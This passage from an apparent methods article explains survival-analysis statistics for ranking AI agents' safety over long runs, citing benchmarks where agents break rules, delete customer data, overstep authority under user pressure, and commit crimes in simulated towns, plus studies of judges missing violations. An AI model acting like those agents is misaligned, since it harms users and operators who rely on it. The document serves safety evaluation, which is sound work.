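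Weighting violations by severity can reverse a ranking late in a run. Suppose model D commits four minor violations in the first five hours of every run and none after that. Model E commits no minor violations, but in one run out of ten it deletes a customer's data at hour 40.

| Measured over 50 hours | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any violation | 100% | 10% |
| Runs with a grave violation | 0% | 10% |
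| Violations per run | 4 | 0.1 |
| Harm per run, if one grave violation equals 20 minor ones | 4 | 2 |
| Harm per run, if one grave violation equals 100 minor ones | 4 | 10 |

In a ten-hour test, E is at least as good as D on every measure. Over 50 hours, D is better if the evaluator looks only at grave violations or counts one grave violation as worse than 40 minor ones. The time to the first violation of any kind would never show this, because every run of D has had one by hour five. The buyer has to decide how many minor violations would be as bad as one grave one, because that weight can't be derived from statistics.

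Reporting minor and grave violations separately avoids hiding that judgment inside a score. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives similar advice to medical researchers who combine several outcomes into one. *Visualising harms in publications of randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Cro and colleagues, 2022) describes a drug trial in which more patients on placebo than on the drug had blood and lymphatic problems. Moderate and severe problems were about equally common in both groups, so the difference came from mild ones.

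When an evaluator scores safety on a scale, the equivalent check is to change the cutoff for failure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) counts a dialogue as failed at the first turn that scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. The paper's safety-trained models lasted longer before failing than the base models did, and they still did so when the cutoff changed.

### Counting repeated violations

If an agent can break a rule many times, the *mean cumulative count* may be more informative than the time to the first violation. This is the average number of violations per run up to a given time, allowing for events that end runs early. *Cumulative burden of 144 conditions, critical care hospitalisation and premature mortality* uses it to measure illness in cancer survivors. A count of 5 per 100 people by age 60 could mean five people with one episode each or one person with five.

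To calculate it, divide the run into short steps and add up

M(t) = Σ K·e/n

over all the steps up to time t. Here e is the number of violations in a step, n is the number of runs still going and under observation, and K is the estimated share of runs that no crash or other exit has ended by then.

Suppose 100 runs produce 20 violations in their first ten hours. At hour ten, 40 runs crash and the tester stops another 30 to save money. The remaining 30 runs produce six more violations by hour 20. The mean cumulative count is 20/100 + 0.6 × 6/30 = 0.32 violations per run. Dividing all 26 violations by 100 runs would give 0.26, which is too low because it assumes the runs the tester stopped would have stayed clean. Treating the crashed runs like the stopped ones would give 0.40, which is too high because a crashed agent commits no more violations. *Parametric Estimation of the Mean Number of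 Events* (Entrop, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to fit a smooth curve to such counts.

Repeat violations matter if the agent would keep working after the first one, perhaps because nobody would notice. If the operator would shut the agent down at once, only the first violation matters. A test that stops at the first violation can't measure repeats.

### Which clock to use

An agent can be much more active in one fifteen-day run than in another. In the Emergence AI simulations, an agent called Kade had the same role and ran on the same Claude model in two towns, but it took 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed one. Comparing the towns by violations per day would therefore give a different result from comparing them by violations per action.

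Changing the clock can also remove a reversal. Models A and B from the opening example swap ranks at 18 hours. Suppose A takes 100 actions an hour and B takes 300.

| Compared over | Cumulative risk, A | Cumulative risk, B |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21% | 26% |
| 2,400 actions (24 hours for A, 8 for B) | 21% | 1.6% |
| 7,200 actions (72 hours for A, 24 for B) | 51% | 26% |
| One job that takes A 10 hours and B 20 | 9.5% | 20% |

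Even after hour ten, B's hazard is only about 0.00007 per action, compared with 0.0001 for A, so B is safer over any given number of actions. But A is safer over 24 hours because B takes three times as many actions in that time. A is also safer for the job in the last row, which takes A 1,000 actions and B 6,000.

A buyer should measure risk against whichever quantity the deployment fixes. An agent that watches a server overnight runs for a set number of hours, so the buyer should compare risk per night. If the amount of work is fixed, the fair comparison is risk per completed job, with each model given the time it needs. Actions and tokens are more useful for explaining failures. Gamage, for example, found that broken formatting rules tracked the number of tokens better than the number of turns. But tokens are an awkward unit for comparing models, because developers divide text into tokens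 differently.

The tasks can also change over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran an email agent on messages from Enron, with and without a memory that built up over time. Cumulative violations rose in both cases, so the paper attributes the trend to changes in the emails rather than to the agent's memory. A faster model would reach the later emails sooner and could seem to deteriorate faster. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the models at the same point in the same sequence of tasks.

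Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, advise researchers to define the clock's starting point before they begin, along with the event, the time scale and who is at risk at each moment. If an agent gets access to customer accounts only after three hours of reading documents, a clock for account misuse that starts at launch includes three hours in which misuse was impossible.

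### Runs that end early

An agent that crashes in its second hour cannot delete a database in its tenth. The crash is a *competing event* because it ends the run and prevents the failure being studied. Giving up or finishing the task can also be a competing event.

The right measure of risk when competing events occur is usually *cumulative incidence*, the probability that a run has had the failure of interest by time t, given that other events may end it first. To fail at time u, a run must reach u without either a failure or an exit. The cumulative incidence is therefore

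F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ G(u)·h(u) du,

where h(u) is the hazard of the failure and G(u) is the share of runs that have had neither event by time u.

A common mistake is to treat a crash as ordinary censoring. Censoring suits a run that the tester stops, because it could have failed later, but a crashed run can't. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, researchers have interpreted the resulting figure as the risk in an ideal world without competing events. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of relapse after stem cell transplants in which treating deaths as censoring gave a five-year risk of 51.5% instead of the correct 31.6%.

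Competing events can reverse a ranking even when the hazards are proportional. Suppose model A never crashes, while model F crashes at a rate of 0.05 per hour and has a violation hazard of 0.02 per hour, twice A's.

| Horizon | A | F, cumulative incidence | F, crashes treated as censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9.5% | 14% | 18% |
| 24 hours | 21% | 23% | 38% |
| 100 hours | 63% | 29% | 86% |

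While running, F is always twice as dangerous as A. Its cumulative incidence still falls below A's after about 28 hours, by which time three in five of its runs have crashed. A buyer who looked only at the 100-hour violation rate would therefore choose F.

The last column is still useful to some buyers, such as an operator who restarts the agent after every crash. If each new run has the same violation hazard as the old one, the chance of a violation over 100 hours of work is 86%. Treating crashed runs as if the tester had stopped them also assumes that crashes are unrelated to the risk of a violation. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, call this noninformative censoring. If the agents that crash were already struggling and about to commit a violation, even 86% would be too low.

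Early exits affect the OpenAgentSafety ranking too. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of tasks ended before the agent reached the risky part, often because it couldn't navigate a website or log in. Vijayvargiya and colleagues left these runs out of their unsafe rates. By the measure that includes attempts, GPT-5 was unsafe in 53% of the remaining runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 63%. But GPT-5 reached the risky part more often, so as a share of all tasks the figures are about 34% and 32%, and GPT-5 drops from third safest of the seven models to fifth. The two-point gap could easily be chance, but GPT-5 no longer has a ten-point advantage. The rates among runs that reached the risky part are the better guide to what would happen if someone fixed DeepSeek-R1's trouble with websites.

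Leaving out runs that testers can't judge may have a similar effect. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, only 9% of inconclusive runs completed the task, compared with 91% of safe runs and 97% of unsafe ones. Only 128 of the 6,560 runs were inconclusive, so they matter little to the overall result. They could matter more when comparing a model that often breaks down with one that doesn't.

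### Deaths in the simulated towns

The early deaths of its agents are not enough to explain why the GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes while the Gemini town had 683. The GPT-5-mini town's ten agents all died within a week, so they lived for at most 70 agent-days in total. At the same rate, ten agents living for 15 days would have committed about four crimes. If the real total was only 35 agent-days, the projection would be about nine. Emergence AI reports that the agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive, so general inactivity may explain both the few crimes and the deaths.

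Early death matters much more for the Grok town. Its agents committed 183 crimes in about four days, or roughly 46 a day. The Gemini town had almost the same daily rate, with 683 crimes over 15 days. Its total was nearly four times as high because its agents stayed alive.

Akkil and colleagues publish raw daily counts of flagged violations, which include failed attempts and false alarms. The Grok town's count was higher than the Gemini town's at first, but it stopped at 414 on April 3, and the Gemini town's count passed it on April 7. Both the early lead and the reversal are relevant to someone choosing a model, but the reversal is not evidence that Grok agents had become safer.

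The mixed town's crime count rose quickly and then leveled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes. According to Emergence AI's first report, the count leveled off at 352 when seven of the ten agents died. Which agents died also matters, because two Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations in the paper's breakdown by agent, and one of them, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Plotting crimes per living agent would help distinguish restraint from a shortage of offenders.

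### Which number to publish

The hazard ratio is the usual summary in medicine, but it is a poor choice when the order of two models may change over time. It averages over periods in which different models are ahead. Hernán also argued that later periods compare only the survivors. *Life expectancy difference and life expectancy ratio* (Dehbi, Royston and Hackshaw, 2017) describes a drug trial in 68 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The hazard ratio of 0.68 suggested a benefit throughout, but the survival curves crossed at about ten months. Up to that point, patients on the drug lived half a month less on average than the control group. Conversations with language models can pose the same problem. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that the risk of an inconsistent answer changed as conversations went on and that the proportional hazards assumption had clear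 limitations.

Dehbi and colleagues prefer the *restricted mean survival time*, the average failure-free time up to a stated horizon τ. It equals the area under the survival curve,

R(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt.

R(10) is the average time a run goes without a failure during its first ten hours. A run that fails at hour four contributes four hours to the average, and if no run failed, R(10) would be ten hours. Models A and B can rank differently on R(10) than on cumulative risk.

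| Horizon | Cumulative risk, A | Cumulative risk, B | Mean failure-free time, A | Mean failure-free time, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9.5% | 2.0% | 9.5 hours | 9.9 hours |
| 24 hours | 21% | 26% | 21.3 hours | 21.9 hours |
| 100 hours | 63% | 84% | 63 hours | 51 hours |

The ranking by cumulative risk reverses at 18 hours, but the ranking by mean failure-free time reverses only at about 32. By 24 hours, more of B's runs than A's have failed, but B's failures came later on average, so B still has the higher mean failure-free time. For a 24-hour run, someone who pays for useful work up to the first failure may reasonably prefer B. A is the better choice if a single failure at any hour would be a disaster.

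Mean failure-free time can also hide when failures happen. Bogdanov and colleagues report an average of about 16.5 steps across all their runs of up to 20 steps. A model would have that average if 17.5% of its runs failed immediately and the rest never failed, or if every run failed between steps 16 and 17. A buyer who needs 20 steps without a failure could use the first model but not the second.

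For most safety decisions, the best headline figure is the cumulative incidence of a serious violation at the intended length of deployment. It estimates the probability of a violation by that point and accounts for deployments that end early. Reports should also show the whole curve, because buyers plan runs of different lengths and a single horizon can hide a sudden change. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tracked how long models kept up with changing instructions in dialogues of up to 50 turns. MiniMax-M2 at first did about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but it declined sharply after turn 10 and was indistinguishable from the second tier of models by turn 15. The test measured skill rather than safety, but a score at turn 10 or turn 15 alone would have missed the change.

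Evaluators have good reason to publish only one number. Few buyers will study 20 curves, and an evaluator who chooses the measure in advance has less room to pick the horizon at which a favored model wins. Curves also make it easier to mistake noise for a pattern, as in the claim that Vioxx was safe for 18 months. Dehbi and colleagues add that mean survival time is less affected by chance than the survival rate at a single moment, because it uses the entire curve. But they say that no single average can adequately describe an effect that clearly changes over time, and recommend separate estimates for early and late periods.

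An evaluator can keep most of the benefits of a single number by choosing its time horizon before testing and treating the rest of the survival curve as supporting information. Phillips and colleagues recommend printing the number of participants still under observation beneath the curve, so readers can see when its right-hand end depends on only a few runs. Crashes and unfinished tasks need a separate curve, because otherwise a model that stops working will look safe.

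## Designing runs that can reveal a reversal

A test can reveal a reversal only if its runs continue past the point where the models' safety ranking changes. The early and late measurements must also differ only in run length. An evaluator meets most of these requirements before the first run starts.

### Decisions to make before testing

The evaluator first chooses which deployment length to study, measured in whichever unit suits the deployment. A ranking for agents that work alone for 24 hours needs a checkpoint at 24 hours and runs that last longer. A ranking for ten-minute jobs may not need long runs.

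The evaluator also freezes the versions of both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and passes back the results. If the provider updates the model on day three of a week-long test, the early failures come from one model and the late ones from another, and the update could have caused an apparent reversal. Changes to the harness can cause the same problem. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures how much scores differ between agent configurations and between runs of the same configuration.

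Every model gets the same scenarios, with the same starting files, permissions and simulated user. Runs of different models should start in mixed order over the same days, so that a faulty server doesn't affect only one model. When testing tasks of different lengths, Zhao similarly shuffled all the requests in an experiment and submitted them as one batch.

The evaluator also sets checkpoints in advance, for example at 1, 10, 24 and 100 hours, and at each checkpoint scores every run on its record up to that point. A separate short test can't replace an early checkpoint, because a model may behave differently at the start of a long task than on a short one.

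Runs should continue well past the suspected crossing. Two curves that have just crossed are still close together, so telling them apart there takes many more runs than it does later.

Finally, the evaluator repeats each scenario, because a single failure doesn't show whether the model always fails there or failed by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict from a single response with the majority verdict from 20 responses to the same prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two agreed 92.5% of the time, and using three responses instead of one raised agreement to 95%.

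More repeats can't make up for too few scenarios, however. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average score into two parts. With M scenarios and N runs of each, it is

(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between scenarios and w is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. Increasing N shrinks only the second part. Suppose a model fails in 10% of runs on average, and its failure rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between scenarios.

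| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 4.5 points |
| 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 4.0 points |
| 125 | 1 | 125 | 2.7 points |
| 125 | 5 | 625 | 2.0 points |

Running 125 scenarios once each gives a more precise estimate than running 25 scenarios 50 times each, with a tenth as many runs. This assumes that the scenarios are a random sample from a wider population of tasks, and that the evaluator wants to know about that population. If the evaluator only wants to know about the 25 scenarios, enough repeats would make the error as small as needed. Testing two models on the same scenarios also makes the comparison between them more precise, because any difficulty that affects both equally cancels out.

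### How many runs a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two risks p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

independent runs of each model.

| Risks to tell apart | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.8% and 4.1% (GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's ranking) | 340 |
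| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

Many safety tests are too small to detect differences of a few points. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compares six models under three kinds of prompt, with about 252 runs per model and prompt type. By the paper's own calculation, that was enough to detect only differences of 10 to 13 points or more. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the three repeats of each setup as independent runs.

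To show a reversal, a study must find that one model is safer early and that the other is safer late. If it has an 80% chance of detecting each difference, its chance of detecting both could be as low as 60%. Raising each chance to 90% guarantees at least an 80% chance of detecting both and takes about a third more runs.

The number of runs needed also depends heavily on when the runs stop. Models A and B from the opening example swap ranks at 18 hours.

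| Horizon | Risk, A | Risk, B | Runs per model | Maximum running time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9.5% | 2.0% | 150 | 1,500 hours |
| 18 hours | 16.5% | 16.5% | no number is enough | |
| 24 hours | 21% | 26% | 1,350 | 32,000 hours |
| 100 hours | 63% | 84% | 70 | 7,000 hours |
| 168 hours | 81% | 96% | 70 | 12,000 hours |

An evaluator who stopped every run at 24 hours to save money would need more than four times as much total running time to detect a reversal as one who continued each run to 100 hours. But a reversal at 100 hours does not show that the order had already changed by hour 24. A buyer with 24-hour jobs either needs the larger test of 24-hour runs or has to accept that the two models are about equally risky at that length.

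The risk may still be substantial when no run fails. If the true risk were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. A risk of about 3% is therefore still plausible after 100 runs without a failure, and a risk of about 1% after 300. A two-sided interval is slightly wider. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), an automatic judge wrongly flagged none of 100 clean runs, and the interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%.

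These limits apply only up to the hour at which the runs stopped. If the hazard is constant, three hundred clean ten-hour runs, or 3,000 clean hours, limit it to about 0.001 per hour, or a 15% risk over a week. If the hazard can rise after hour ten, the same runs put no limit on the risk over a week.

### The same task at two lengths

Zhao's tests of the prefix assumption show why evaluators should run the same task, with the same opening steps, at more than one length. The task was a chain of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step it multiplied the last result by one coefficient and added another. A 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, and a program could check every step.

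In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Three further comparisons on the same model, two of them on the same fresh set of chains, gave gaps of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. On gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer, Zhao compared the first 48 steps of 48-step and 96-step tasks and found a gap of 31.5 points.

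In one of the repeat experiments, making the task longer hurt Qwen3-8B mostly near the end of the steps that the short and long versions shared. Among runs that were still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48. A survival curve built from separate short and long tasks would mix this effect of task length with any change in hazard during a run.

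Zhao used a *sign-flip test* to check whether chance could explain the gaps. For each chain, Zhao took the share of short-task runs that got the first 24 steps right and subtracted the share of long-task runs that did. If length made no difference, each result would be as likely to be positive as negative. Zhao then flipped the signs of these differences at random 20,000 times, recalculating the average each time. In the pilot, the difference was positive for 65 chains, negative for 17 and zero for 18, and fewer than one in 10,000 random flips gave an average as large as the real one. The test assumes that the runs are independent, but it doesn't assume a bell curve or any particular form of hazard.

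A longer task gives the model more to read and more to do. Zhao separated these effects by giving Qwen3-8B the long lists but asking for only the first 24 results. The longer lists added 11.5 points to the gap, the request for more steps added 1.3, and the sentence telling the model to stop early subtracted 3.3, for a total of 9.5 points. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists added 16.9 points and the request for more steps added 11.4. Splitting a job into smaller requests might therefore not help a buyer if each request still includes all the documents.

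The other check uses only the long runs. Let P(t) be the chance that a run of a particular chain is still correct after step t. With a constant hazard, the second t steps are as safe as the first t, so P(2t) = P(t)². If P(2t) is smaller than P(t)², the second t steps are more dangerous. The evaluator has to square P(t) separately for each chain, because averaging over easy and hard chains first can make a constant hazard seem to fall. Zhao therefore estimated P(t)² for each chain as the share of pairs of runs that were both correct at step t.

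In the pilot's 48-step tasks, the average of P(48) was 49.5 points below the average of P(24)². On gpt-oss-20b's 96-step tasks, the average of P(96) was 13.2 points below the average of P(48)². So for at least some chains, the second half was more dangerous than the first, though the hazard didn't necessarily rise at every step. This conclusion doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

None of this involved harmful behavior or an agent using tools. A safety version could use short and long versions of an office job, with the same opening documents and the same opportunity to break a rule at the same point in both. The agent would need to know from the start how long the job is. A third version, with all the documents but only the short job, would separate the effect of reading more from the effect of doing more work. This would be harder to build than Zhao's test, because an agent's actions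 change its surroundings and two runs soon stop being comparable step by step. The violation also has to be fairly common, because if it occurs in only 1% or 2% of runs, nearly every pair will tie at zero.

To provide evidence about rankings, the test would also need to run several models at the same lengths. Zhao's two models ran at different lengths, so the gaps of 15.5 and 31.5 points do not show which one worsens more with longer tasks.

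### A safety test at four and ten turns

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied a paired design to safety in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They built 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios in which another model plays a user who pushes the agent to overstep its authority. In one, the user wants the agent to close a building permit while a fire-safety inspection is still pending. The main comparison of 12 models allowed at most four turns. Jia and colleagues also ran 180 of the scenarios with a limit of ten turns, keeping the model, instructions and simulated user's settings the same.

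| Type of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe, up to 4 turns | Unsafe, up to 10 turns | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% | 0.035 |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 0.031 |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 1.000 |
| Other 14 types | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% | not reported |

*Long-horizon instability* means small errors build up into larger ones, and *objective drift* means the agent gradually replaces its original goal. Only long-horizon instability got worse with time, although both sound like problems that should.

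The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same result at both lengths. If length made no difference, a change from safe to unsafe would be as likely as the reverse. For long-horizon instability, the reported p-value matches six changes to unsafe and none to safe, since 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.031. The p-value across all 180 scenarios matches 17 changes to unsafe and six to safe.

Those six changes from unsafe to safe show a weakness in the design. A run that is unsafe by turn four can't be safe by turn ten, so the two results must come from separate runs, and some of the changes must be noise. Scoring each ten-turn run at turn four as well would have removed this noise, and repeating each scenario at each length would have shown how large it was.

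The experiment also can't show whether the models' order changed. Five models shared the 180 scenarios, about 36 each if spread evenly, and Jia and colleagues don't report results for each model. One of the five, GPT-5.4, also played the user and judged the runs. Human annotators checked 160 four-turn runs from the main test, agreeing with GPT-5.4's verdicts 78% of the time and with each other 80% of the time.

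Pairing can also reduce the number of runs needed to compare two models. Suppose one model fails in 10% of scenarios, and another fails in the same ones plus a further 10%. Running both models on about 80 scenarios would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 200 runs per model in an unpaired test. Pairing helps less if the models fail in unrelated scenarios. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, used a pilot with five random seeds to estimate how often paired runs would disagree, chose a sample of 92 pairs on that basis, and excluded the pilot's results from the final analysis. It also fixed the analysis plan for a newer model before anyone looked at that model's results.

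### Cheaper designs and how they can mislead

An evaluator can combine many short runs with a few long ones. The safest way is to give every run the same long task and stop most of them early. With 300 runs, for example, the evaluator might stop 250 at hour ten and let 50 continue to hour 100. This takes at most 7,500 hours instead of 30,000, and all 300 runs contribute to the first part of the survival curve. The evaluator should choose at random, before the test, which runs will continue. If the evaluator keeps the runs that seem to be going well, the late part of the curve will look too safe.

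The risk estimate for the 90 hours after hour ten still depends on at most 50 runs. Even if none of them fails in that period, the risk could be about 6%. Using short tasks for the 250 short runs would also cause a problem, because Zhao found that a model can do worse on the same opening steps when they are part of a longer task.

Another option is to save the state of a run at, say, hour 40 and start several new runs from it. Medical statisticians call this *delayed entry*, because a patient joins the study after the clock has started. Each new run should count as at risk only from hour 40. Counting its first 40 hours as observed and clean would make the model look too safe, because runs that failed before then were excluded. If 90% of full runs are clean at hour 40, and 80% of the restarted runs stay clean for the next 24 hours, then an estimated 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of runs are clean at hour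 64.

Restarting from saved histories works only if each model's histories are a random sample of its own clean runs. Giving every model the same history for fairness would instead measure how each model continues a run it may not have produced. In the earlier frailty example, model B was more dangerous on runs taken over from model A than on its own surviving runs. Restarts from the same history also share whatever went wrong in it, so 200 restarts from ten histories provide much less evidence than 200 full runs.

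Restarting a run from a cleaned-up history can remove the problem the evaluator is looking for. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate fell back to the level of a short task. This may help anyone who can check intermediate results and restart, but the lower error rate would greatly understate late risk in an uninterrupted run. A faithful restart needs the full context, including mistakes, along with the agent's files, notes and memory.

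Engineers often test equipment under extra heat or voltage to make rare faults appear sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this method to language models by sending the same prompt many times and raising the temperature, a setting that makes responses more random. On about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, models that scored about the same with three responses per prompt could have substantially different failure rates with more responses.

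Broadwater treats every response as an independent trial. The method gathers evidence about rare failures faster but, like other repeated sampling, can't show whether a model becomes more dangerous late in a long run. An evaluator could instead imitate a long run by stressing the model, for example by filling its context with text at the start. This works only if the stress affects each model as real length does, which it may not. In Gamage's test of formatting rules, adding 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions hurt Mistral Large 3 much more than Nemotron 120B at turn 5. So a ranking under stress can suggest which models to run for longer, but it can't replace the long runs.

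### Scoring very long runs

Evaluators also need a way to find the violations in each run. AISI released a tool for this, *Transect*, in October 2026 (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). The paper demonstrates it on a single research project by a Claude Opus 4.7 agent that produced almost 13 million tokens. The agent launched 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the text, and its harness condensed the main agent's context eight times. Transect places such events on a timeline, uses a language model to label what the agent was doing at each turn, and links each label to the original text so that a person can check it.

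Opus 4.7 also labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this measures consistency and not accuracy, which would require labels from human experts. The labels described research activities such as debugging and writing, which may be easier or harder to recognize than a safety violation. A safety evaluator would have to examine the sub-agents' work too, since a violation could easily occur there.

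To plot a survival curve, the evaluator needs to know when the first violation happened, and current models are much worse at identifying this than at noticing that something went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models audit agent runs that averaged 24 steps and involved no attacker. Its F1 score, out of 100, is high only if the model finds most of the problems and raises few false alarms.

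| Task | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run was unsafe | 80 | 91 |
| Find the risky steps, to within three steps | 59 | 90 |
| Find them and name the exact type of failure | 37 | 73 |

Performance also fell when the models were given only part of a run. Wang and colleagues cut unsafe runs off just after the first risky action and mixed them with openings from safe runs. The best score was 64, and most general-purpose models tended to label runs safe. This is a problem for scoring at checkpoints because, if a judge misses a violation at the first checkpoint and detects its consequences at the next, the estimated hazard will be too low early and too high later. If this happens more often with one model than with another, the published curves could cross when the true ones do not.

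Judges may also miss more in longer runs. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a language model's score for catching rogue actions early fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. If a judge caught 71% of unsafe short runs and 47% of unsafe long ones, the measured rate of unsafe runs would stay at about 7% even if the true rate rose from 10% to 15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge's findings with a full human review of a restaurant-ordering agent in real use. The judge missed most of the problems, especially those spread over several turns.

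Where possible, the software should record violations itself. Jia and colleagues' simulated tools logged every forbidden call, and these logs matched the language-model judges' verdicts in about 81% to 85% of runs. Some of the mismatches were probably violations that involved no forbidden tool, so an evaluator still needs a judge to detect those.

Planting known violations directly measures what a judge misses. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of runs containing one of four kinds of hidden fault, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same judge to check each step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. An evaluator could plant violations at hours 2, 20 and 60 in clean runs from each model, then compare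 how many the judge catches. If it catches fewer at hour 60, or fewer in one model's runs than in another's, the evaluator would need to correct the survival curves before comparing them.

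## Testing whether two risk curves cross

Two estimated survival curves can cross by chance, especially near the start of the runs or where few runs remain, so an evaluator needs a test to tell a real crossing from noise. The log-rank test, the usual test for survival data, is a poor choice because it adds up differences over time, so a model's early advantage and later disadvantage can cancel out.

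### How the log-rank test works

The log-rank test starts from the assumption that both models have the same hazard at every moment, and then goes through the failures in order. Suppose a run fails at hour three, when 194 runs of model A and 199 runs of model B are still going. If the models were equally risky, the chance that the failed run was one of A's would be 194/393, or 0.49. The evaluator adds 0.49 to A's expected failures, and adds 1 to A's observed failures if the run really was A's. After the last failure, the evaluator calculates

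Z = Σ(O − E) / √ΣV,

where O − E is the observed minus the expected count at each failure. V is the variance of that count, n_A·n_B/(n_A + n_B)², where n_A and n_B are the numbers of runs still going. A value of Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The table applies this to models A and B from the opening example, with 200 runs of each. A's hazard is 0.01 per hour throughout, while B's is 0.002 for the first ten hours and 0.02 after that. The counts are averages, rounded to whole runs.

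| Hours | Failures, B | Failures, A | Expected failures, A | Difference for A | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 4 | 19 | 11 | +8 | +8 |
| 10–18 | 29 | 14 | 21 | −7 | +1 |
| 18–24 | 19 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −4 |
| 24–100 | 116 | 84 | 118 | −34 | −38 |

The result depends on when the runs stop. If they stop at hour ten, A has eight more failures than expected, and the test shows that B is safer (p ≈ 0.001). By hour 18, A's excess is close to zero and p is about 0.9. At hour 24, p is about 0.4, even though B had a fifth of A's risk at hour ten. At hour 100, the test shows that A is safer (p < 0.0001), but the result doesn't show that B was ever safer.

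### Alternatives to the log-rank test

*Weighted log-rank tests* multiply the differences by weights before summing them. The Fleming–Harrington family uses the weight S^ρ(1 − S)^γ, where S is the share of runs, pooled across both models, that have not yet failed. Setting ρ = 1 and γ = 0 emphasizes early failures, and setting ρ = 0 and γ = 1 emphasizes late ones. These tests are sensitive to differences in the period they emphasize but can miss differences elsewhere.

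A late-weighted test can also favor the wrong model. Model C from the opening section behaves like B until hour 15 and like A afterward, so it has a lower cumulative risk than A at every horizon. With 2,000 fifteen-hour runs of each model, a late-weighted test would typically rate C as worse (p ≈ 0.02), because it gives little weight to C's advantage in the first ten hours. Klinglmüller and colleagues describe a *modestly weighted* version that avoids this problem. Its weights start at 1, rise until a chosen time and then stay constant. A significant result in a model's favor then means it has better survival at one or more horizons.

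*MaxCombo* runs several weighted tests, takes the largest result and adjusts the p-value for having tried several. It is useful if nobody knows in advance when the models will differ, but it doesn't show which model is safer at which horizon.

The *two-stage procedure* begins with an ordinary log-rank test and stops if the result is significant. Otherwise it runs a second test whose weights change sign at a possible crossing point, so that differences in opposite directions before and after that point add up instead of canceling. If the runs of A and B lasted 100 hours, the procedure would stop at the first stage and never check for a crossing.

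Evaluators can also compare restricted mean survival times, the average failure-free times up to a chosen horizon. The difference between two models' averages is easy to interpret, but very different curves can have the same average. For example, A and B have almost equal averages at 32 hours, even though 27% of A's runs and 37% of B's have failed by then. A test based on the area between the curves counts every gap as positive, whichever model is ahead, so it can detect curves that cross but can't show which model leads.

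The most direct method compares cumulative risks at a horizon chosen in advance. This suits a buyer whose runs last that long, but it does not measure differences at other horizons.

The next table shows what several of these tests would typically give for 200 runs each of A and B, all stopped at hour 24.

| Test | Typical result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | No clear difference | 0.4 |
| Early-weighted log-rank | No clear difference | 0.5 |
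| Late-weighted log-rank | B worse | 0.02 |
| MaxCombo | Curves differ | 0.04 |
| Mean failure-free time | B ahead by half an hour, not significant | 0.3 |
| Cumulative risk at hour 10 | B safer | 0.001 |
| Cumulative risk at hour 24 | A ahead, not significant | 0.3 |

An evaluator who chose the test after seeing the data could report that B is safer, that B is worse or that the models are about the same.

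### How the tests compare in simulations and real trials

The best test depends mainly on where the curves cross. Li and colleagues ran 21 tests on simulated pairs of groups with 20 to 100 subjects each, repeating each setting 5,000 times. The table shows how often three of the tests detected a difference with 50 subjects per group, when the simulation followed everyone until they failed.

| Pattern | Log-rank | Two-stage | Neyman's smooth test |
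|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional hazards | 99% | 98% | 97% |
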